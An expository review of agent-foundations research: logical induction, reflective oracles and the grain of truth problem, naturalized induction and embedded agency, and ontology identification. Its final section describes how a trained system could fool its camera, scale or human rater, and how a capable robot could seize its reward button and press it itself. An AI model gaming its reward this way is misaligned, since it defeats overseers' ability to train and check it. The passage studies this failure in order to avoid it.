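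The program then looks for prices at which the firm cannot gain. It uses the following adjustment for each sentence:

new price = price + number of shares the firm would buy, held between 0 and 1

Selling counts as buying a negative number. The adjustment is continuous because the orders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs $0, so neither trade can make money, whatever turns out to be true.

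The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices that limit the firm's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm gains less than $1 in total, so neither the firm nor any trader inside the firm exploits the market.

### What logical inductors achieve

Most of the theorems about logical inductors are proved like the worked example, by showing that if the prices had a certain fault, some trader could exploit it.

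| Property | Guarantee | How a trader would profit from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence settles down. | If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high each time. |
| Coherence in the limit | The final prices form a probability distribution over complete theories. | If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the proof and gain 10 cents on each. |
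| Timely learning | The nth theorem in an easily listed series has a price near $1 by day n, once n is large enough. | The patient trader buys one share at a time and waits for each proof. |
| Non-dogmatism | The price of a sentence approaches 0 only if the theory refutes it, and $1 only if the theory proves it. | If an unrefuted sentence became almost free, a trader could buy shares at 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, and own any number for under $1. |
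| Statistical patterns | If no efficient method can predict which claims in a series are true, their prices approach the share that are true. | If one claim in ten is true but the price keeps falling to 8 cents, a trader who buys at that price gains 2 cents a share on average. |

The last row covers claims such as "this digit of π is a 7" for digits too far out to calculate. A logical inductor learns to give each such claim a probability of about 10% until the prover proves or disproves it.

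Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors are *calibrated* in a qualified sense. Among the claims in a series that the market priced near 80 cents, the share that are true approaches 80% if it approaches any fixed value. It may not do so if, for example, the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit of π determines whether the claims in a block are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is right for each claim, but after a block of a billion true claims, far more than half of the claims so far have been true. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share comes close to the right figure again and again. Another theorem concerns trust in one's own future probabilities, which bears on how an agent could trust a smarter successor.

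### What the theorems leave out

The algorithm is far too slow to use. To test one list of prices, it tries every combination of truth values for the sentences that the firm trades. Forty sentences give about 1.1 trillion combinations for each list, and the firm takes in more traders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues called the running time "abysmal" and compared their method to Solomonoff induction, which people also study as an ideal.

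The lack of guarantees for any particular day is a deeper problem, because a faster computer would not fix it. The theorem on timely learning does not specify how large "large enough" is. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a deadline by which its price will be close to $1. If one could, aிsecond program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable in Peano arithmetic, by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the deadline on which the price was still too low. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability in Peano arithmetic for every sentence.

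They also proved that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. A market could therefore price 1 + 1 = 2 at zero for its first trillion days and still be a logical inductor, so logical induction does not answer the Open Philanthropy adviser's objection to guarantees that hold only in the limit.

Giving up Gaifman's condition also has a drawback. Suppose that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. A logical inductor working from Peano arithmetic would verify the claim for 4, 6, 8 and every later case, but the probability it assigns to the general claim would still converge to a value below 1. The impossibility results show that any computable method that is both coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic must fail Gaifman's condition somewhere, so this drawback is a poor reason to prefer a rival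 method.

A logical inductor also can't be directed to concentrate on claims related to one conjecture, as a mathematician would. The algorithm spreads its computation over whatever its traders trade, and it finds new patterns by trying every possible trader. Garrabrant and colleagues also had no guarantee that it gives sensible probabilities for what would follow if a false statement were true, which matters for its use in decision theory. MIRI told donors in 2016 that it was unclear how far logical induction could lead towards a general theory of ideal bounded reasoning.

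### Later work

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and David Krueger named two gaps in the theory of logical induction. It sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can do, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task requires. They wanted a theory of bounded reasoning that could predict the results of machine learning experiments without anyone having to run them. Logical induction is a long way from that, because its theorems describe what a reasoner eventually gets right but not when it does so.

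Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, moved from beliefs to choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions without being able to work out all the consequences of its options. It tests, infinitely often, each efficiently computable hypothesis that predicts high rewards, and follows those whose predictions prove accurate. Part of the motivation is that assuming logical omniscience can produce contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as they normally do in a game, where each player tries to predict the others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a "folk theorem" (a result about the range of outcomes that repeated play can sustain) on the strategies such agents can converge to. Their theory doesn't require coherent probabilities for every sentence, but again no finite record can confirm or refute that an agent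 meets the standard, because it calls for testing hypotheses infinitely often.

The agenda recommends a 2014 report by Paul Christiano for its box on impossible possibilities. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked for a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value, which further arguments can revise. The estimator treats two things as unrelated until an argument connects them.

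Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how this works. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were unrelated, about one number in (ln N)² would begin a pair. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, which doubles the estimate. Similar arguments about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on refine it.

A logical inductor has to find such patterns in past theorems, whereas a heuristic estimator receives the reasons and only has to weigh them, which could take much less computation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a good estimator should have, found no existing candidate with all of them, and left open whether such an estimator exists.

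### Verdict

The question about impossible possibilities, read literally, had an answer before Soares and Fallenstein asked it. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an algorithm Demski published in 2012 was computable and coherent in the limit. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement, because a reasoner can meet it and still have absurd beliefs about every sentence until it finds a proof. It is harder to assign reasonable probabilities before finding a proof, and logical induction was the first method to do this for such a wide range of patterns. The question's status is *solved for idealized agents*, because the logical induction algorithm needs an impractical amount of computing power.

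The problem of logical priors is only *partly answered*. The final prices of a logical inductor are coherent, a program can approximate them, and they give the extensions of Peano arithmetic nonzero probability, as the agenda wanted. But the theorems give no reason to prefer one acceptable set of prices for undecidable sentences to another, and they do not constrain the prices on the first days. Garrabrant and colleagues had to decide for themselves what "satisfactory" means, but they did not choose only requirements they could meet. Many of the seventeen on their list come from philosophers and logicians of the 1950s and 1960s, and the algorithm fails several of them. It meets twelve, although Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to meet only two, computability and resistance to exploitation.

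Both questions were *reformulated*. Garrabrant and colleagues asked which probabilities no efficient trader can exploit, instead of which probabilities are satisfactory. Later researchers asked instead which choices a limited agent should make and which estimates a set of arguments supports. The exploitability criterion improves on the original question because it is precisely defined and implies a dozen desirable properties. It is still the wrong criterion for an engineer, because a market can meet it and be wrong about everything for as long as anyone will use that market.

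## Agents that predict equally capable agents

A logical inductor is uncertain because it has not finished its calculations. More computing power would reduce that uncertainty, but no amount would let an agent predict an equally powerful agent that is trying to predict it.

The game of matching pennies shows why. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of each other's source code. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second can predict this and will choose tails. But the first player can predict that too, and will choose tails instead. If both play to win, no pair of choices allows both to predict correctly. If each program tries to predict the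 other by running its code, both run forever.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theory normally analyzes matching pennies using a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In this game's equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. The concept does not explain how players who don't initially know each other's strategies would come to play this way.

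In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and always maximizes its expected payoff given those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs assign nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. They called this nonzero probability a grain of truth.

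The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing optimally, given beliefs of their own. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies 𝒫, and starting probabilities w over it, such that

- w(π) > 0 for every strategy π in 𝒫, and
- some strategy that is optimal for a player with beliefs w is itself in 𝒫.

Small classes can satisfy both conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but they both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Suppose the players repeat this game, and 𝒫 contains the strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", one for each t and one with no final round. A player who expects an opponent of this kind should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect first. That plan is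 also in 𝒫. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the class no longer contains the optimal strategy.

AIXI has the same problem. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so they don't include an environment containing a second AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the grain of truth with realizability, the assumption that the truth is among a learner's hypotheses. For a single learner, this assumption may be unrealistic but is usually consistent. In a game it can be contradictory, because each player's behaviour depends on what the others believe.

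Several impossibility results, including one that Dean Foster and Peyton Young published in 2001, suggested that the problem had no interesting solution. A rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If someone changes the payoffs by tiny random amounts drawn from a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so rational players stop randomizing. But a player who could predict a deterministic opponent would exploit that opponent. Foster and Young concluded that, with probability one, such players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

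### Its place in MIRI's programme

Leike and his co-authors took the grain of truth problem from the game theory literature and from a list of open problems that Marcus Hutter published in 2009. The problem is not in any of the 2014 agenda's fifteen boxes, and their paper does not cite the agenda. Fallenstein and colleagues cite the agenda only as background, when discussing why people might want to model an agent as an ordinary part of its environment.

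MIRI researchers have nevertheless presented the solution as a success of the programme. Critch's January 2017 slides, *Recent Work on Agent Foundations for Robust and Beneficial AI*, listed it among the highlights of the previous two years, along with logical induction and a result on programs that cooperate by proof. This is reasonable as a description of MIRI's output, since two of the solution's three authors worked there, but it does not show how many of the problems in its agendas MIRI solved.

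The work is closest to the box on naturalized induction, which concerns agents that learn about a world containing them. Fallenstein and her co-authors wanted agents that could find other agents in their environment the same way they find rocks or clouds, whereas classical game theory begins with a list of the players.

### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can report whether any normal program will halt, but not whether a program that consults the oracle will halt. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. Two equally capable players can't use these oracles to predict each other, because each would need a stronger oracle than the other has.

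A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a given fraction p.

| Probability that M outputs 1 | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always yes |
| Below p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, at random if necessary |

These rules cover programs that always halt with an output of 0 or 1. The rules are looser for programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. Between those values it may give either answer, which in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

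Allowing the oracle to randomize prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always say yes. Then q would be 1.
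- If q is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always say no. Then q would be 0.

Each case leads to a contradiction, so q is exactly 1/2. The program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle can answer at random.

Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that there is an oracle that follows the rules for all programs at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as the construction of a logical inductor does.

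An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions, A and B, whose expected utilities lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(EU(A) − EU(B) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this exceeds one half. If A is better, the answer is yes. If B is better, it is no. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either choice is optimal. The program can refer to other agents that choose in the same way. Nobody gets caught in an endless loop, because each agent asks the oracle about the program instead of running it.

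In matching pennies, this forces both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability. If the second player chose heads more than half the time, the oracle's answers would make the first player choose heads every time. That would make the second player choose tails every time, which contradicts the assumption that the second player favored heads. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved more generally that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium.

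### The 2016 theorem

The 2015 result concerns single games between players who already know each other's programs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extended it to players who learn over an unlimited series of moves.

Their solution fixes one reflective oracle and considers the class of all strategies that a program with access to it can compute. This class includes every computable strategy. They showed in two steps that it also includes the optimal strategy for a player whose beliefs cover the whole class.

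The player first computes its predictions by averaging over all the programs in the class. It needs an oracle for this because no program can determine in general which others will run forever. A reflective oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so a program with access to it can compute the average. The player then chooses the best action. It can estimate the value of each action to any precision, but it may never establish that two values are exactly equal. The oracle solves this by comparing the values and breaking ties at random.

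Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to its answers. The program lists all possible questions and builds a table of approximate answers to the first k of them. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to look for answers that break the rules, then tries to extend the table to question k + 1, and backtracks if every extension fails. Each answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when it has. There are about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions, although the search need not visit them all.

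Players can give the truth nonzero probability (a "grain of truth") and still never discover it if they do not know what game they are in. Suppose that in repeated matching pennies the first player cycles through heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, and either could win every round by changing strategy. But if both start out almost certain that any deviation will lose them all future reward, neither ever experiments, so neither finds out that this belief is false.

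*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true before picking again. The player therefore occasionally tries every hypothesis that remains plausible. The main theorem is that if all players do this in any computable game, for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player is within ε of its best possible response approaches 1. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

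This is weaker than learning to play well in every situation, because the players don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Like the theorems on logical induction, the result gives no limit on how long the learning might take.

### The extension to known games

Two of the 2016 paper's three authors later reported a gap in it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, August 2025) says that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Kalai and Lehrer's players are Bayesians who know their own payoffs and never experiment just for the sake of it, whereas the 2016 paper proved convergence for Thompson sampling. The 2016 paper also said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply to Bayesian players, but it neither explicitly defined the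 required class of strategies nor proved the claim.

Wyeth and colleagues define the class and prove that it meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. It follows that Bayesian players in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. The new proof does not require each player to know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had claimed was necessary. Wyeth and colleagues also extend reflective oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number, so that players can have different sets of moves. They keep the Thompson sampling result, with fuller proofs, for unknown extensive-form games, which unfold over many moves and in which players may see different things.

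They also explain why Foster and Young's result does not apply. Their own theorem covers only computable payoffs, which are countable, so a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range almost certainly falls outside it. In the games the theorem does cover, the oracle can produce the exact ties that Foster and Young considered infinitely unlikely. How it divides the missing probability of programs that never halt affects the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. Foster and Young's impossibility result therefore still holds for the games it describes.

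The 2025 release applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Its inventors assumed that the agent's strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers, but gave no example of such a class. Reflective oracles provide one. A proof that Self-AIXI converges to optimal behaviour still needs a further technical condition, which nobody has shown to hold for any class. Self-prediction is also central to later work on embedded universal predictive intelligence.

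### What the oracle assumes

There are many reflective oracles, and all the players have to use the same one. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must choose the left or the right side of the road, with a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both choose at random and fail to coordinate half the time. Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle, rather than the players' reasoning, determines which equilibrium they reach.

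This is a serious limitation for predicting how separately built agents would behave. The theorems do not cover agents with different oracles, which could each be certain of a different equilibrium. Wyeth and his co-authors call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

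Some reflective oracles also can't be computed, even in the limit, because an oracle can assign any output probabilities to programs that never halt, including a pattern that no program could calculate. The limit-computable oracle avoids this problem, but its answers are reliable only after an unknown amount of computation.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein described their solution as purely theoretical, though they hoped people could derive practical methods from it. The later paper doesn't offer a practical method. Demski and Garrabrant, who call reflective oracles "a very general solution" to the grain of truth problem, note that agents based on them still need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. A logical inductor doesn't need to know all the consequences of its beliefs, but the work on reflective oracles doesn't show how agents with such limited knowledge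 could predict one another.

### Verdict

The grain of truth problem is solved for idealized agents. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved it for agents that use Thompson sampling, and Wyeth and his co-authors solved the version that Kalai and Lehrer posed. Research has continued, and it is still an open question which reflective oracles a computer can approximate and whether other solutions exist.

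## Learning about a world that contains the learner

A reflective oracle lets an agent consider worlds that contain agents as capable as itself. But the agent is still outside the world, receiving observations and sending back actions. In the box on naturalized induction, Soares and Fallenstein asked what learning means for an agent that is computed by its own environment. They split this into four questions that have simple answers when the agent and environment are separate.

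| Question | Answer for a separate agent | Why it fails for an embedded one |
|---|---|---|
| What is the induction problem? | Predict the next input and, for AIXI, choose the next output. | Both ends of the channel belong to one physical system. |
| Which environments embed the agent? | The question doesn't arise, because any program can be the environment. | Many programs contain nothing that computes the agent. |
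| What simplicity prior ranges over them? | A program of n bits gets weight 2⁻ⁿ. | The weights cover the wrong set of environments. |
| How is the agent scored? | By the accuracy of its predictions, or by its total reward. | The score depends on the agent's inputs and ignores what happens to the world. |

Soares and Fallenstein added that an embedded agent is always logically uncertain, because to predict its world fully it would have to predict its own computation, which it has not finished.

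### What AIXI leaves out

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a dualist. AIXI treats its policy, its rule for picking actions, as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". The paper compares this to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons.

Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI can pull a rope that drops an anvil on the computer running AIXI. Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses return a blank screen and no reward after the anvil falls. Others return nothing, since the mathematics allows an interaction to end. So AIXI can give some probability to its inputs stopping, but no hypothesis includes the reason, that the anvil would hit the machine choosing the actions. AIXI has no direct way to infer the danger from what it knows about computers,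 and it cannot learn from an accident it doesn't survive.

Partial damage shows the failure more clearly. If the anvil altered one line of AIXI's program, a different policy would choose its later actions, but AIXI would have planned as though the original policy were still choosing them.

The most direct repair is to have one Solomonoff predictor forecast both the agent's actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this *joint AIXI* and proved that it can fail in a very simple environment, where the reward is the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability the joint model assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary model keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

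The failure may never occur in practice. It arises on uncomputable sequences that Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary picks, whereas a working agent would pick its own actions. They also proved that the predictor can learn any computable deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

### Hypotheses that include the learner

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor tried another approach, defining reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, and so is the learner. This gives a simplicity prior, the third item in the box, over a class of worlds, some of which contain the learner. It only partly answers the second question, because the definition doesn't distinguish those worlds from the ones that don't contain the learner. The agent still exchanges observations and actions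 with its environment and maximizes reward.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate it better and better over time. That is a stronger result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. They see one serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own intelligence.

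An embedded learner is also smaller than its world, so it needs to learn from models that cover only part of what happens. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that the reflective predictor can do this. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to. If every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, but the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern, ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even the rule for the even-numbered bits.

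Kusum constructs a hypothesis that predicts a repeat at each even position and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The oracle makes this construction legitimate, because any hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts is already in the predictor's class. If the hypothesis takes K bits to describe, then

Σ ln(1/pₜ) ≤ (K + C) · ln 2

where the sum runs over the even positions, pₜ is the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came, and C is a constant. The right-hand side doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, so pₜ must approach 1. Whatever produces the odd bits makes no difference.

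This result covers only prediction, since Kusum's learner takes no actions. The learner can use partial models, but it is not small in any practical sense because it still weighs every hypothesis in an infinite class.

### Redrawing the boundary

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared as a series of posts in 2018, made naturalized induction part of a wider problem of world-models. It did not offer a prior or a scoring rule. It pointed out that an agent smaller than its world cannot hold even one complete hypothesis about that world, which undermines the third question as the 2014 agenda put it. The task becomes reasoning well when the truth is not among the hypotheses.

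In 2020 Garrabrant proposed *Cartesian frames*, which let the modeller choose where to draw the line between agent and environment. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of options. The same worlds can have many frames, and the theory describes how these relate. For example, one frame might treat a person as the agent, while another treats the company that employs the person as the agent.

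An agent *controls* a fact if it has one option that makes the fact true and another that makes it false, whatever the environment does. It *observes* a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing the first if the fact is true and the second if it is false. These definitions involve no probabilities, and they imply that no agent can both control and observe the same fact. An agent that did both would have the option "make the fact false if it is true, and true if it is false", and no possible world fits that description.

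Cartesian frames are relevant to the second question because they give a precise way to describe where an agent is within a set of possible worlds. They are at most a preliminary step toward solving the boxed problem, since they don't specify which worlds run a given algorithm and include no prior, learning rule or score.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel made the most direct attempt at this problem in 2021. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, they presented a decision theory that they said "realizes naturalized induction". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. The agent values an action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. If it knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 30% and 60%, it values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 30 cents and the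 same bet on tails at 40 cents.

Kosoy and Appel apply such hypotheses jointly to the state of the physical world and the results of computations. The *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the physical world is running. For example, suppose that under some hypothesis a screen displays the output of program P and has no connection to program Q. If the screen shows 1, P's output must be 1, so the world contains a fact about P. But the screen is compatible with any output of Q, so the hypothesis gives no reason to think that Q is running.

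This test requires sets of distributions. A single distribution already assigns a probability to each output of Q, so changing Q's output would conflict with the hypothesis too. Nearly every program would then count as running everywhere.

The theory gives at least a partial answer to each of the four questions. The worlds that embed an agent are those that run its program, and a simplicity prior can weight the hypotheses. The agent's score depends on which computations run and what they output, not on its own observations. The theory describes a world in which the anvil has fallen as one that no longer runs the later steps of the agent's program.

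The drawback is that the theory restricts what the agent can want. The bridge transform can establish that a program must be running, but never that it isn't. An agent that judged by the worst case and disliked some computation would therefore assume that the computation was running no matter what the agent did. To avoid this, the theory allows only goals for which an additional running computation is never a loss. This *monotonicity principle* conflicts with common human preferences, since most people would rather that a mind in constant agony did not exist.

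About a year after publication, Kosoy considered this conflict the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion, though the theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction. The objection is especially serious for alignment, where the theory is meant to describe agents that pursue human goals.

### Agents that predict their own actions

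A different line of work kept AIXI's rewards and changed what the agent predicts. *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It picks the action that would be best if it then acted as it predicts it will. Each choice improves slightly on the predicted policy, and the agent learns to predict these improvements, so in effect it looks further and further ahead. Under certain conditions its behaviour converges to AIXI's. But it updates its beliefs about itself only on its actions and its beliefs about the environment only on what it observes, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment.

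Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, merged the two sets. Most of the team works at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. Their hypotheses are *universes*, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. After a history h, an action a changes the weight of a universe λ by Bayes' rule:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

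Here ρ is the average prediction over all universes, weighted by their current probabilities. The agent's own choice is now evidence about everything else in the universe.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent might think two universes equally likely, one in which each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9 and one in which that probability is 0.1. If the agent cooperates, its probability for the first universe rises to 0.9, and its probability that the opponent cooperates is 0.82. If it defects, the latter probability is 0.18. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so the agent cooperates, although its action has no effect on the opponent. Choosing this way is called evidential decision theory.

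Meulemans and colleagues analysed a repeated version with two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose both start at 20%, and policies that would defect forever against a defector make up a tenth of the prior. Both agents defect at first. A copy would always make the same move, but most independent policies would eventually cooperate, so the odds that the other is a copy rise towards 0.2 to 0.08. Once the odds pass even, both agents switch to cooperation for good. If they start at 5%, the odds never get above 0.05 to 0.095, so they defect forever.

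The prior therefore determines the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high starting probability on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is reasonable for copies but gives less guidance about agents that are merely similar.

More generally, they proved that in infinitely repeated games, such agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

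The proof assumes a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent's own planning. To meet this condition, Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles and also devised an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses cover all computable universes and include programs that can consult the predictor itself. They proved that such a predictor exists. The prior also must not rule out any possible action, because the agent could not work out what would follow from an action it was certain not to take.

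Outside repeated games with known payoffs, the results are much weaker. Meulemans and colleagues showed that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent may never correct false beliefs about moves it never makes, as in repeated matching pennies. They also showed that in this general setting an agent with ordinary, separate beliefs can reach the same equilibria. Such an agent cooperates with its copy because it wrongly believes that its action causes the copy's action. Merged beliefs give the agent a better reason for its behaviour but do not make new behaviour possible.

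The theory also weakens the case for Self-AIXI's method of looking one step ahead. Meulemans and colleagues report that the technical condition Self-AIXI's convergence proof relies on fails for priors like Solomonoff's. They substitute an agent that explicitly plans further ahead as time passes.

How such an agent would treat the anvil depends on how it plans. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, some of the universes it considers can include a blow after which its actions become random. But the version that plans optimally ignores its self-model when planning and assumes it will choose every later action freely, so it would make AIXI's mistake about damage even though it has a model that could correct it. The versions that look a limited number of steps ahead use the self-model for everything after those steps, so they could take the damage into account.

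### Verdict

Naturalized induction is *partly answered*. Reflective AIXI and its self-predicting successors address the questions about environments and priors in the same way, by using a class of hypotheses large enough to include the learner. They all still score the agent by a reward it receives as input, an approach Soares and Fallenstein had rejected. Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces that reward with a different scoring rule, but the rule excludes many human goals.

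Defining an embedded agent would not have been enough on its own. In 2012, before the agenda appeared, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had modelled an agent as just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter say this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

The question was *reformulated* more than once. The successor questions are how to learn from partial models, where to draw an agent's boundary, which programs a world is running, and what an agent's own actions reveal. Work on them does not form a single theory, because the self-predicting agents need a single prior while the bridge transform does not work without sets of distributions. Research remains most active on the reflective versions of AIXI, which differ least from the model that the box was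 meant to replace.

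## Goals about the world rather than about sensor readings

An embedded version of AIXI that maximizes reward still has a goal about its own input, whereas people usually want something outside the machine, such as a cure or a meal. To build a system that pursues such a thing, its designers have to define it, find it in the system's learned model, and train the system to pursue it instead of a measurement of it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee the others. A chemist can define diamond exactly without being able to locate it among the parameters of a neural network, and a system whose model includes diamonds may still work only to make a camera show one.

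### The diamond and the sandwich

Soares and Fallenstein picked an example in which the goal is easy to define. In their example, an agent's score is the amount of diamond in the world after it has acted, where "diamond" means a specific arrangement of atoms. The agent's model of the world could be almost any program, like the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction, and no part of it is labeled "carbon atom". Finding atoms in a program that simulates atoms may be feasible. Finding them in a program that simulates quantum physics is much harder, because the goal is defined in terms of atoms and the model is not.

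An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things a description refers to. The questions in the box on ontology identification are how to find a goal's ontology inside a world-model and which types of world-model make this possible.

The box on multi-level world-models comes from the problem of teaching values by example. People could label states of the agent's world-model as good or bad, but the labels might stop making sense when the agent revises its model. If people label observations instead, the agent has to work out which objects the labels refer to before it can learn which outcomes are good. Soares and Fallenstein thought this probably required models with several levels of description, and asked how to build them from sense data in a form that allows ontology identification.

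In 2016, Taylor and colleagues concentrated on training, using the example of a system that should put food in a room. Its trainers might place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or a person in the room might press a reward button whenever there is food. The training data would fit the intended goal and the goal of fooling the camera, scale and person equally well. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, adds that a sufficiently capable robot would have an incentive to take the reward button and press it itself. Better sensors would be harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues did not expect them to solve the problem for highly capable systems.

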